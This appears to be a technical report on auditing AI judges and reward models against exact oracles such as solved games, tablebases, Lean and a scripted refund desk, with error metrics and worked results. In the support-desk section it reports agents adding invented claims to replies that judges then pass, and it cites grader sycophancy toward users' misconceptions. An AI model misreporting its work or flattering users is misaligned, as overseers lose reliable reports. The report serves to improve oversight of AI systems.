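# Using exactly solved domains to audit how AI evaluators and judges score agents

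## Automated graders and exactly solved domains

AI developers now use AI systems to score the work of other AI systems because there is too much of it for people to read. Mistakes in the scores matter because the scores determine how models rank on benchmarks and which behaviour training reinforces. One way to measure these mistakes is to have the AI grader score work that a program can check with certainty, such as moves in a solved game or steps in a formal proof, and compare its scores with the program's.

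### Agents, judges and reward models

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The model issues a command, such as a database query or a move in a game, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or runs out of steps. The agent's *trajectory* is the full record of the run, including its tool calls or moves, their results, and the final answer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

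A *grader* is any automated system that scores an agent's work. Many graders are *LLM judges*, general-purpose large language models prompted to rate another system's output, compare two outputs, or pass or fail one. A *reward model* gets its standards from training instead of a prompt. Developers usually build one by further training a language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer. They then use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several answers.

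A grade can be a pass or fail, a number on a scale, or a choice between two outputs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the LLM judge its name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and described the drawbacks of pairwise comparisons and single scores. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. The judge can also grade against a reference answer if one exists.

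### Human agreement as the standard

Developers usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Anthropic describes human grading as "gold standard quality" and recommends it for calibrating model-based graders. Zheng and colleagues set the pattern by having GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions. On the first turn of each conversation, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting.

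Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, explicitly tested how closely AI judges resemble human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and a judge counted as human-like if its kappa with the annotators fell within one standard deviation of that average. Of 54 models, 23 met both this test and a minimum correlation with the human scores. Four more agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed among themselves, which Han and colleagues thought could mean either greater reliability or oversimplified judgment. Their method cannot distinguish these explanations because its only standard of correctness is the annotators' scores.

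How much people disagree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts comparing deliverables agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader matched them 66% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), where raters applied narrow pass-or-fail criteria, people agreed on 99.8% of verdicts and the grader matched them on 96.2%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements to answer length, format, the handling of refusals and personal taste. Such disagreements need not involve a mistake, so an audit that compares a grader with one annotator can't tell a difference in taste from an error.

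Human oversights do more damage. In *EduPanel* (2026), experimenters planted errors in an AI judge's output on teaching videos. Experts who checked the output caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Tone can also mislead people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that an answer's assertiveness skewed how annotators marked its errors, and that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. That makes one finding by Zheng and colleagues hard to interpret. When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the voter GPT-4's judgment, and in 34% of cases the voter was willing to switch. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but the result would be the same if voters were deferring to a confident explanation.

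People and automated graders may also make the same mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), both human raters and the reward model used for Claude 2 chose a well-written endorsement of a user's misconception over a truthful correction a non-negligible fraction of the time. When people and the grader choose the same false answer, an agreement study counts it as a success for the grader. Graders can learn such preferences from their training data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) gives examples from an Anthropic preference dataset in which the human label favours a verbose or misleading answer over an accurate one.

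Graders' tastes overlap only partly with people's, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest margins often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate. Graders also have preferences of their own. In a small check with two annotators and 30 pairs, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that people chose the answer with markdown formatting 57% of the time, while four of five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Comparing graders with people can expose a preference like this one, which people do not share to the same degree, but not the preferences they have in common.

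Comparing graders with each other has the same limitation. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three judge models from different companies marked answers from three systems and ranked the systems identically. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but three judges with a common fault would also agree.

### JudgeBench and objective correctness

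Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to questions that had a right answer. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. It endorsed a wrong answer to one elementary problem that it solved when asked separately. When GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then shown that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

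Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *JudgeBench* from cases of this kind. They argued that crowdsourced raters under time pressure cannot reliably check hard proofs or code, and may favor whichever answer is longer or looks more plausible. So they started from existing exam, reasoning, mathematics and programming questions that come with a known answer and a program to check responses. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o and kept only the questions on which it had produced at least one right and one wrong response. They paired each right response with a wrong one to make a test item. Because the same model wrote both responses, differences in style give a judge little help. The final set has 350 pairs.

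Each judge compared every pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. It earned credit for choosing the right response both times, or for choosing it once and declaring a tie once. Under this rule, a judge that picked at random once per pair and kept that choice would score 50%, and a judge that picked at random each time would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write a reference answer first. The best model, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%. Five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, close to the scores of much larger general-purpose models.

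Judging was about as hard as answering. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and scored 56.6% as a judge. It did better as a judge than as a solver on mathematics (75% against 59%) but worse on coding (60% against 74%).

These scores are now out of date. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the labels, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% and GPT-5.4 matched 81.2%. The procedure was more lenient than in the earlier study, with one verdict per pair and ties excluded, although Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, rose from 56.6% to 66.7% without being a newer model, which gives a rough estimate of the procedure's effect. Even with ten points subtracted, the best judges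 have improved a great deal.

In the same data, agreement with human preferences poorly predicts the ability to choose the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, whose labels are experts' preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench. Skill at choosing the correct answer also doesn't guarantee consistent judgments. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) covers 26 judges of programming work, and all were unstable when the experimenters changed the order of the responses, renamed variables or inserted misleading comments.

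JudgeBench leaves two gaps that matter for scoring agents. First, a judge's choice between two responses shows which one it ranks higher, but not whether it would have passed the wrong one if shown only that response. Second, the checking programs look mainly at final results, so a response that reached the right multiple-choice option through bad reasoning would still be labeled "correct". An agent's grader may have to mark each of the many steps in a trajectory.

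*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on sequences of tool calls. It took its reference scores from a program because a second language model's reliability would also have been in question. Without a reference sequence to consult, judges of all sizes tested gave scores on hard requests that were 77% to 82% aligned with the program's. But the hard requests were ambiguous rewrites of easier ones, and the reference sequences stayed the same. An ambiguous request can have more than one acceptable plan, so some of the disagreement may come from the reference rather than the judges. In a check on 120 hard records, the program agreed with human judgment 92.7% of the time. Anthropic reports a clearer example of an incomplete reference, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but failed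 the test as written.

### Exactly solved domains

These program-scored tests lack a program that can check answers nobody anticipated. An *exactly solved domain* is a family of tasks in which a program, the *oracle*, can determine without human opinion whether any answer or step is right. The oracle may be a game solver, a constraint checker, a proof checker or a scripted environment.

Tic-tac-toe is the smallest familiar example. Take this position, with O to move:

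```
 X | . | .
---+---+---
 . | O | .
---+---+---
 . | . | X
```

Here a move is right if it keeps the best result still available to the player. A solver that plays out every continuation finds that O can draw by taking any of the four edge squares and loses by taking either free corner. Suppose an agent playing O takes the top-right corner, and an LLM judge approves the move, commenting that corners are valuable and that this one threatens to complete a diagonal. Both remarks are true, but the move loses. X answers in the bottom-left corner, which blocks the diagonal and leaves X one square short of a line in both the left column and the bottom row. O can block only one of them. A human reader with a casual knowledge of the game might well have agreed with the judge. The solver marks the move as a loss however persuasive the commentary is.

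The judge in this example made a *false acceptance*, which means it passed wrong work. If the agent had correctly taken an edge square and the judge had failed the move as too passive, that would have been a *false rejection*, which means failing right work. An audit has to count both errors, because a grader can avoid every false rejection by passing everything, or every false acceptance by failing everything. To turn the counts into rates, the auditor divides false acceptances by the amount of wrong work in the test and false rejections by the amount of right work.

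To audit a grader, the auditor collects work whose correctness an oracle has determined, has the grader mark it without seeing the oracle's verdicts, and counts the false acceptances and false rejections. The auditor then considers what those error rates imply for the scores the same grader gives agents on tasks that have no oracle. If a grader accepts a fifth of all losing moves in a solved game, for example, some of the successes it reports on other tasks may be failures too. How many depends on how often the agents fail on those tasks and whether the grader errs at the same rate outside the game, and the oracle can't establish either.

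## Choosing a domain and the program that knows the answer

An audit can find only the mistakes that its oracle can label, so the auditor has to choose the domain first. Solved games, puzzles, formal proofs and scripted environments all have oracles, but some can label every step of a trajectory and others only the final result. Domains also differ in how hard the auditor can make the items and how closely they resemble the work agents do.

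### Solved games

Games such as chess and Connect Four, which have two players, no chance and no hidden information, allow an exact definition of a mistake. Every position has a *minimax value*, which is the result that follows if both players play perfectly from there. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, defines it recursively. If $M(p)$ is the set of legal moves in position $p$, and $p \cdot m$ is the position after move $m$, then

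$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{value}(p) & \text{if the game is over at } p, \\ \max_{m \in M(p)} -V(p \cdot m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The value is always from the viewpoint of the player to move. The minus sign appears because the turn passes to the opponent, whose win is the player's loss. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the tic-tac-toe position in the previous section has the value 0 for O. Each edge move keeps that value, and each move to a free corner lowers it to −1. A move is a mistake exactly when it lowers the value for the player who makes it.

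Most games have too many positions for anyone to compute the value of each one, so researchers distinguish three levels of solution. An *ultra-weak* solution establishes the value of the starting position, possibly without a strategy for achieving it. For the board game Hex, a short argument proves that the first player can force a win but doesn't show how. A *weak* solution adds a strategy that secures the starting value against any replies. A *strong* solution gives the value and the best play for every position that legal play can reach. An auditor needs a strong solution to be able to label any move that agents might make.

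A weak solution, such as the one for Othello, doesn't give the exact value of every position. *Othello Is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that perfect play on the standard board ends in a draw. The game has roughly $10^{28}$ positions, but the proof needed the results of only about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The program never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. After an agent's mistake, the proof may give only a bound, such as "at least a draw", in which case the auditor can't tell whether the next move threw away a win.

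Late Othello positions are still usable because a search program can solve them on demand. Takizawa's program examined an average of about a billion positions for each of the 1.5 billion subproblems. At its reported speed, an average subproblem takes about half a minute on one 3 GHz processor core, though some positions take much longer.

Takizawa's later paper proposes an intermediate level, the *semi-strong* solution, which gives exact values for every position that can arise when one player follows a fixed optimal policy and the other plays anything. This suits an audit in which the agent always plays against the solving program, because the auditor can label every move the agent makes and every alternative it had, however often it errs. Two imperfect agents playing each other can reach positions the solution doesn't cover. In Connect Four, the full game has 9,074 times as many positions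 as the semi-strong solution covers.

Connect Four has a strong solution. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed an 89.6 GB table of the outcome of every position in 47 hours on a single processor core. The program first works forwards to find all the positions that can occur after each number of moves, then works backwards from the full board to determine their outcomes. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a draw if no move wins but some move draws, and a loss otherwise.

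Some solvers provide more than the outcome. The Connect Four solver used in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) also gives the exact number of moves to the end of the game, though the paper's Hex oracle does not. An auditor with this number could count a needlessly slow win as a fault, but would then have to include that rule in the grader's instructions.

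The solver itself needs testing. The results from solved games, later in this report, include a case where the Connect Four reference was faulty. For *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, Gévay and Danner (2014) wrote a separate program that compared the value of every position in their tables with the values of the positions that could follow it. Card games with hidden hands pose a different problem, because whether a move is right can depend on which equilibrium the reference assumes.

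### Chess endgames and human error

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but *tablebases* provide exact solutions for its endgames by storing the value of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programs build them backwards from checkmate. The complete 7-piece set covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 TB, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Developers can query the set through a public interface to get the value of every legal move.

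Coverage is incomplete beyond seven pieces. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial 8-piece tablebase that covers only positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other. These make up 1.3% of legal 8-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy format, wrote in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (under the name syzygy) that he does not expect a full 8-piece set before the end of 2030.

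Tablebases can supply very hard items. In an endgame from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move. A tablebase now shows it at once. Under chess's 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Some theoretical wins take longer than that, so the auditor has to use the same rule for the labels and the grader's instructions.

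Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, set the precedent for this kind of audit, though they tested human chess players instead of a grader. They searched about 200 million amateur games and a million games between top players for positions with at most six pieces. They looked up each move in a tablebase and called it a *blunder* if it worsened the player's minimax value. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move can make those worse. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. A grader audit should also leave out lost positions, because every move in them counts as right and a grader that passes everything would get a perfect score on them.

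Anderson and colleagues could have covered whole games by using a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human but only estimates who is ahead. They decided against it because an engine may prefer one move when another leads to the same result, and calling the second move an error would mix the player's mistakes with the engine's preferences. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which evaluates LLM-written chess commentary, does use engine scores. It converts a score $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, into an estimated chance of winning:

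$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right).$$

By this formula, a move that loses a pawn's worth of advantage lowers the player's winning chances by about nine percentage points in a level position, but by only one when the player is ten pawns ahead. This conversion makes the labels more sensible, but they still depend on an estimate and on how large a drop counts as a mistake.

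With exact labels, Anderson and colleagues could separate the player's skill from the difficulty of the position. They measured difficulty by *blunder potential*, $\beta$, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple model fitted the results well. If a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

$$\frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}.$$

The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c \approx 100$ for the top players. With these values, the model gives error rates of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players when 50% of the possible moves are blunders, and about 38% and 8% when 90% are. Difficulty mattered so much that players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and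 safe moves, measures of difficulty predicted blunders with 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. Adding ratings or time to the difficulty measures did not improve the predictions.

An error rate therefore means little without a description of the items, and an auditor who compares two graders should give them the same positions. Blunder potential may be a poor guide to what graders find hard, though, since a grader usually sees one proposed move and must judge whether the opponent can punish it. Another of the study's results may be more relevant. In positions with only one safe move, players blundered more often when the opponent would then have had many ways to go wrong, perhaps because the punishment was harder to see. The relation reversed in positions with only one possible blunder, and Anderson and colleagues left the reason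 as an open question.

### Moves of equal value

A position often has several optimal moves. In the tic-tac-toe example, all four edge squares draw, so a judge that prefers one of them is not wrong. An oracle that returns a single best move leaves out the others. The semi-strong solution, for instance, breaks ties between equally good moves by a fixed rule, so an auditor who used its choice as the answer key would mark the other optimal moves wrong.

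One drawing move can even be preferable to another. Gévay and Danner studied Nine Men's Morris, a board game that is a draw with perfect play. A program that relied only on the strong solution drew many games even against novices, because it treated all draws alike and often drifted into positions that were easy for its opponent. Gévay and Danner therefore computed an *ultra-strong* solution, which never gives up the minimax value but is designed to get more from an opponent who makes mistakes. It ranks drawn positions by the kind of endgame that best play leads to.

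On a games website, the new ultra-strong program won 18 of 36 games against players with the title of master, while the program based on the strong solution alone won 11 of 47. Those samples are small, but matches of at least 200 games against a conventional search program showed the same pattern. The ultra-strong program won 57% of games against the weakest version of that opponent and 25% against the strongest, while the strong-solution program won 17% and 12%.

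These rankings can't serve as exact labels, because they rest on a rule of thumb about which endgames are difficult. Gévay and Danner lowered one endgame's rank by hand because it seemed too high, and the program then won more often. A cruder ranking based on the difference in piece count did better than theirs at three of the four opponent strengths. So when a judge prefers one drawing move to another, the minimax value can't show that the judge is wrong.

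For pairwise tests, the auditor should pair moves with different values. For pass-or-fail tests, the instructions should ask whether the move keeps the best available result, because a grader asked only whether a move is "good" might reasonably fail one that draws in theory but makes the draw hard to hold.

Correct steps don't always produce a correct outcome either. Pieces in Nine Men's Morris can move back and forth, so a player can stay in a winning position at every move and never win. Gévay and Danner's tables therefore also store the number of moves to the end. In a game like this, the auditor needs to label the result of the whole trajectory as well as each move. Connect Four doesn't have this problem because every move fills a square.

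### Puzzles and rule checkers

For a puzzle, the oracle is usually a *constraint checker*, a program that tests an answer against each rule. A sudoku checker confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the original digits are unchanged. A properly set sudoku has only one solution, so comparing the answer with a stored key would work just as well, but many other puzzles have several. For example, there are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. An auditor who stored only one of them as the key would label the other 91 wrong and record a false acceptance whenever the grader correctly passed one.

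Single steps are harder to label than complete answers. Suppose an agent has to schedule meetings A, B and C in three time slots, with A before B. If the agent first puts B in the first slot, it has broken no rule yet, because A has no slot. A program that checks only for broken rules would pass this step, although no valid schedule can follow from it. To label the step correctly, the oracle needs a solver that searches for a way to complete the schedule. It also needs a search to check a claim that a puzzle has no solution or that an answer is the shortest possible.

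Auditors can make puzzles harder by adding items and rules. Checking a complete answer usually stays fast, but solving can become very slow, so an auditor may be able to label complete answers to puzzles that are too large for labelling partial ones. Checking doesn't show whether an agent reasoned its way to a valid answer or guessed it. A solver can confirm that a deduction such as "A can't go last" holds in every solution, but not that it follows from the reasons the agent gave. Scheduling and planning puzzles resemble agents' ordinary work more than board games do, since the puzzles and the work both involve meeting several requirements at once.

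### Formal proofs and their translation

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Its trusted core, the kernel, checks every inference. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, unless the proof uses a bypass such as the keyword `sorry`, which closes a goal without proving it. Problems can range from school exercises to research mathematics, and Lean can check individual steps as well as whole proofs. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, so the auditor needs a proof of its negation before labeling it false.

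Lean also can't check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem in English. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two differ. They had eight AI systems translate up to 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as a well-formed statement, and each of two LLM judges gave it at least 9 out of 10. For every system, more translations compiled than were counted as faithful, with gaps from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

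The agent with the largest gap was built on GPT-5.2 and could revise its work using Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, to check whether the judges were wrong. The majority confirmed 54 as real translation errors, which account for 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap. Access to Lean's feedback raised the share that compiled by 49 points, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that the judges rejected.

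One confirmed error was in the Lean translation of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Textbook authors assume the matrices have inverses, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the translation but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false. One of the two LLM judges gave the translation 10 out of 10.

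Newer models seem to make far fewer of these errors. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only four of those. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and the same procedure missed about one error in six on translations that people had labelled. However, Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, which is independent evidence that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent.

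Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, found a way to detect some mistranslations without a judge. If a problem has only one answer, a faithful translation should be provable for only one answer. In their example, some children share 12 candies and get 4 each, so there are 3 children. The translation left out that each child gets 4 and asked only for a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

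This test flagged at least 6.1% of the translations by three open-weight models and 1.8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rates are probably higher, because the test catches an error only if the prover finds proofs for two different answers. When Lin and colleagues showed the 225 flagged translations from the open-weight models to two LLM judges, both judges called 17 of them faithful. Both reversed all 17 verdicts after being told that two answers had passed Lean.

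Even a faithful translation can allow a useless answer. A system asked to find all real $x$ such that $x^2 = 4$ can answer "the set of all $x$ such that $x^2 = 4$", and Lean will accept a proof that this is correct.

An auditor can avoid the translation gap by giving the grader the formal statement and proof. But this tests the grader on Lean code, and many agents write their mathematics in English. If the items are in English, people who know both the mathematics and Lean should check each translation before the auditor relies on its label.

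### Exact and executable labels

A label that a program produces automatically is not necessarily exact. The most common example is a unit test, which runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and it writes one that always returns the second. A test with the inputs 2 and 5 passes, even though the function is wrong whenever the first number is larger. Unit tests give an exact label only if they cover every possible input, which is rarely feasible. Otherwise the auditor needs a formal proof that the code meets its specification.

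Scripted environments fall between the two. The program that runs the environment holds its full state, so it can determine with certainty whether a refund went through or a reservation exists, and it can check every action against the script's rules. Whether it can also check that the customer got what they needed depends on how completely the script's author specified success, as the airline-policy loophole in the previous section showed. Of these domains, the scripted support desk described in the next section is the closest to agents' everyday work.

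Inexact labels distort an audit because when a label is wrong, the auditor counts a correct grade as a mistake. If 5% of the solutions labelled "right" contain a bug that the tests missed, a perfect grader would appear to have a false rejection rate of 5%. This matters more as judges improve, and the best ones now disagree with so few of JudgeBench's labels that even a few percent of wrong labels could account for most of their measured errors. Auditors can still use tests and engine scores for work that no exact oracle covers, but they should report those results separately.

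| Domain | Oracle | What it certifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and other strongly solved games | Look-up table or solver | The value of every position, and so whether each move is a mistake | Little resemblance to most agents' work |
| Chess endgames | Tablebase | The value of every position with up to seven pieces | No labels for openings or middlegames |
| Othello and other weakly solved games | Stored proof and search program | The starting value and a strategy that secures it | Possibly only a bound after a mistake |
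| Constraint puzzles | Rule checker, with a solver for partial answers | Whether a complete answer obeys every rule | Slow labelling of steps in large puzzles; no check on the reasoning |
| Formal proofs | Lean | That this proof proves this formal statement | The formal statement may not match the English problem |
| Scripted environments | The program that runs the environment | The final state and whether each action followed the script's rules | The script may omit acceptable solutions |
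| Code with unit tests (executable, not exact) | Test suite | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Bugs on all other inputs |

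## Building the set of items to be graded

An audit set needs both correct and incorrect work. Correct work is easy to get, because the oracle can produce it or confirm that an agent's run is correct. Incorrect work takes more thought, because the auditor can collect mistakes that agents made on their own or plant mistakes in correct runs, and a grader's measured error rate can differ a good deal between the two.

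### Natural and injected errors

Natural errors are the kind the grader will have to judge in use, but labeling them without an oracle takes a lot of work. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 200 tasks for *AgentProcessBench* and had two people label each of the 8,509 steps as effective, neutral or harmful. The two agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. In failed runs, incorrect steps made up 65% of all steps on one benchmark and 32% on another. Question-answering tasks often went wrong at the start, while tool-heavy tasks tended to fail later, when the agent broke a policy. The agent with the lowest success rate still had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and had fewer chances to make mistakes.

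With an oracle, nobody has to label mistakes by hand. In Connect Four, for example, the auditor can let agents play and use the solver's table to find their mistakes. But some kinds of mistake will still be rarer than others. If agents rarely fail to block a winning threat, hundreds of games may yield only a handful of missed blocks, too few to estimate how often the grader overlooks them.

Injecting faults lets the auditor control the mix of items. The auditor makes a single edit to a correct run, and so knows the fault's location and type. Software engineers have tested their bug detectors this way for half a century, calling it mutation testing, and researchers now do the same with Lean proofs. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine such edits for agents' runs, including changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a made-up tool and cutting the run off halfway.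 Another edit pads the run with repeated steps, which makes the worse run longer, so a grader that rewards length will prefer it.

KC assumes that each edit makes the run worse, which is doubtful for some edits because an agent can often do without one of its intermediate reasoning steps. An auditor with an oracle can check each edited run and throw out any that is still correct. For example, in the earlier tic-tac-toe position, replacing one edge move with another does not introduce a fault.

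### A scripted support desk

The most complete worked example, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), simulates a customer-support desk that handles refund requests. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the order is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate if no refund is due, and reply with only what the records support. Each case follows one of six scenarios. Two call for a refund, one of them reduced by a restocking fee, and four call for escalation.

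The simulated desk is deliberately permissive. Like a real payment system, it will refund an order even if nobody checked that the order was eligible. If it blocked such calls, no agent could reach the right outcome by breaking the rules, and the auditor couldn't test whether a judge detects that kind of violation.

A fixed script produces the correct runs. To make a faulty run, a program edits the script's list of calls at one step and replays the edited list in a fresh copy of the desk, so every result in the record comes from the environment. A faulty run's *clean parent* is the correct run it was made from. The test set has 400 runs, with 100 correct runs and 50 for each of six fault types. In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer still gets the right refund or escalation.

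Mohammadi used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, as two judges. The *reply-only judge* received the customer's request and the agent's final reply and had to decide whether the reply resolved the case. The *step-checking judge* received the whole trajectory and had to check each step against the procedure. The table gives the share of each fault type that each judge flagged, with paired discrimination (explained below) in brackets.

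| Fault | Outcome still right? | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Yes | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | Yes | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Only for full-price refunds | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
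| Stops early and sends a holding message | No | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

### Paired discrimination

The faults in the first four rows leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge read the same text for the faulty run as for its clean parent. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, although it had no way to detect them.

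It did so because it also flagged many clean runs. It rejected 23 of the 34 clean refunds but only 10 of the 66 clean escalations. Two of the four fault types can occur only in refund cases, and it flagged about three-quarters of the runs with those faults. It flagged about a third of the runs with the other two types, which are spread over all six scenarios. The apparent differences in its skill across fault types came from where the program had placed the faults.

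*Paired discrimination* corrects for this. It is the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their clean parents. For $n$ pairs,

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n},$$

where $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run and $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the parent. Pairs in which it flags both or neither cancel out. Put in terms of acceptance, $\Delta$ is the share of clean parents that the judge passes minus the share of faulty runs that it passes. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0. The reply-only judge scored 0 on all four types.

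The raw flag rate is also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt two months later on a newer version of the serving software, the reply-only judge's flag rates on these four types fell to between 20% and 26%, but its paired discrimination was still zero.

Separating the faults by whether the outcome survived doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of those that didn't, but these rates make it look better at catching serious errors than it is. Subtracting the flag rates on clean parents leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, all from the two fault types that change the reply.

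The results for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, show how badly a conventional score can mislead. When told to check each step, it flagged all 100 clean runs and 297 of the 300 faulty ones. It caught 99% of the faults and had an F1 score of 0.85. (F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags that are correct.) Any judge that flags everything gets about that score when three-quarters of the runs are faulty. Its paired discrimination was −0.01. It did name the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its output contained some information about the faults even though its verdicts had almost none.

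The 14-billion-parameter step-checking judge did far better, flagging all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Because there were only 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false rejection rate extends to 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6% and 5% of the runs in everyday use were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would fall on correct runs.

The judge was weak at detecting invented promises, missing 41 of 50. The program added one of four fixed sentences to each reply. The judge caught the one about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. One of the missed replies ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave a confidence of 92%. In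 at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. Because the 50 runs shared four sentences, they amount to little more than four test items, so an auditor who injects faults into text needs many different wordings.

These rates are for two small models well behind current ones, but the zeros in the table will hold for any judge, however capable, that sees only the request and the reply.

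### What the grader can see

The auditor should record whether each fault changes what the grader is shown. Faults that make no visible change can't be used to measure the grader's skill, but they are useful as a control. Paired discrimination on them should be zero apart from random variation. If it isn't, information about the label is reaching the grader by some other route.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same design to agents working in simulated health records. The set has 416 faulty runs, made from 193 correct ones by introducing eight types of fault, such as a tenfold dose error or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges saw different amounts of each run. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their paired discrimination was about zero. When they saw the full trajectory and were told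 to check each step, their paired discrimination rose to 0.75.

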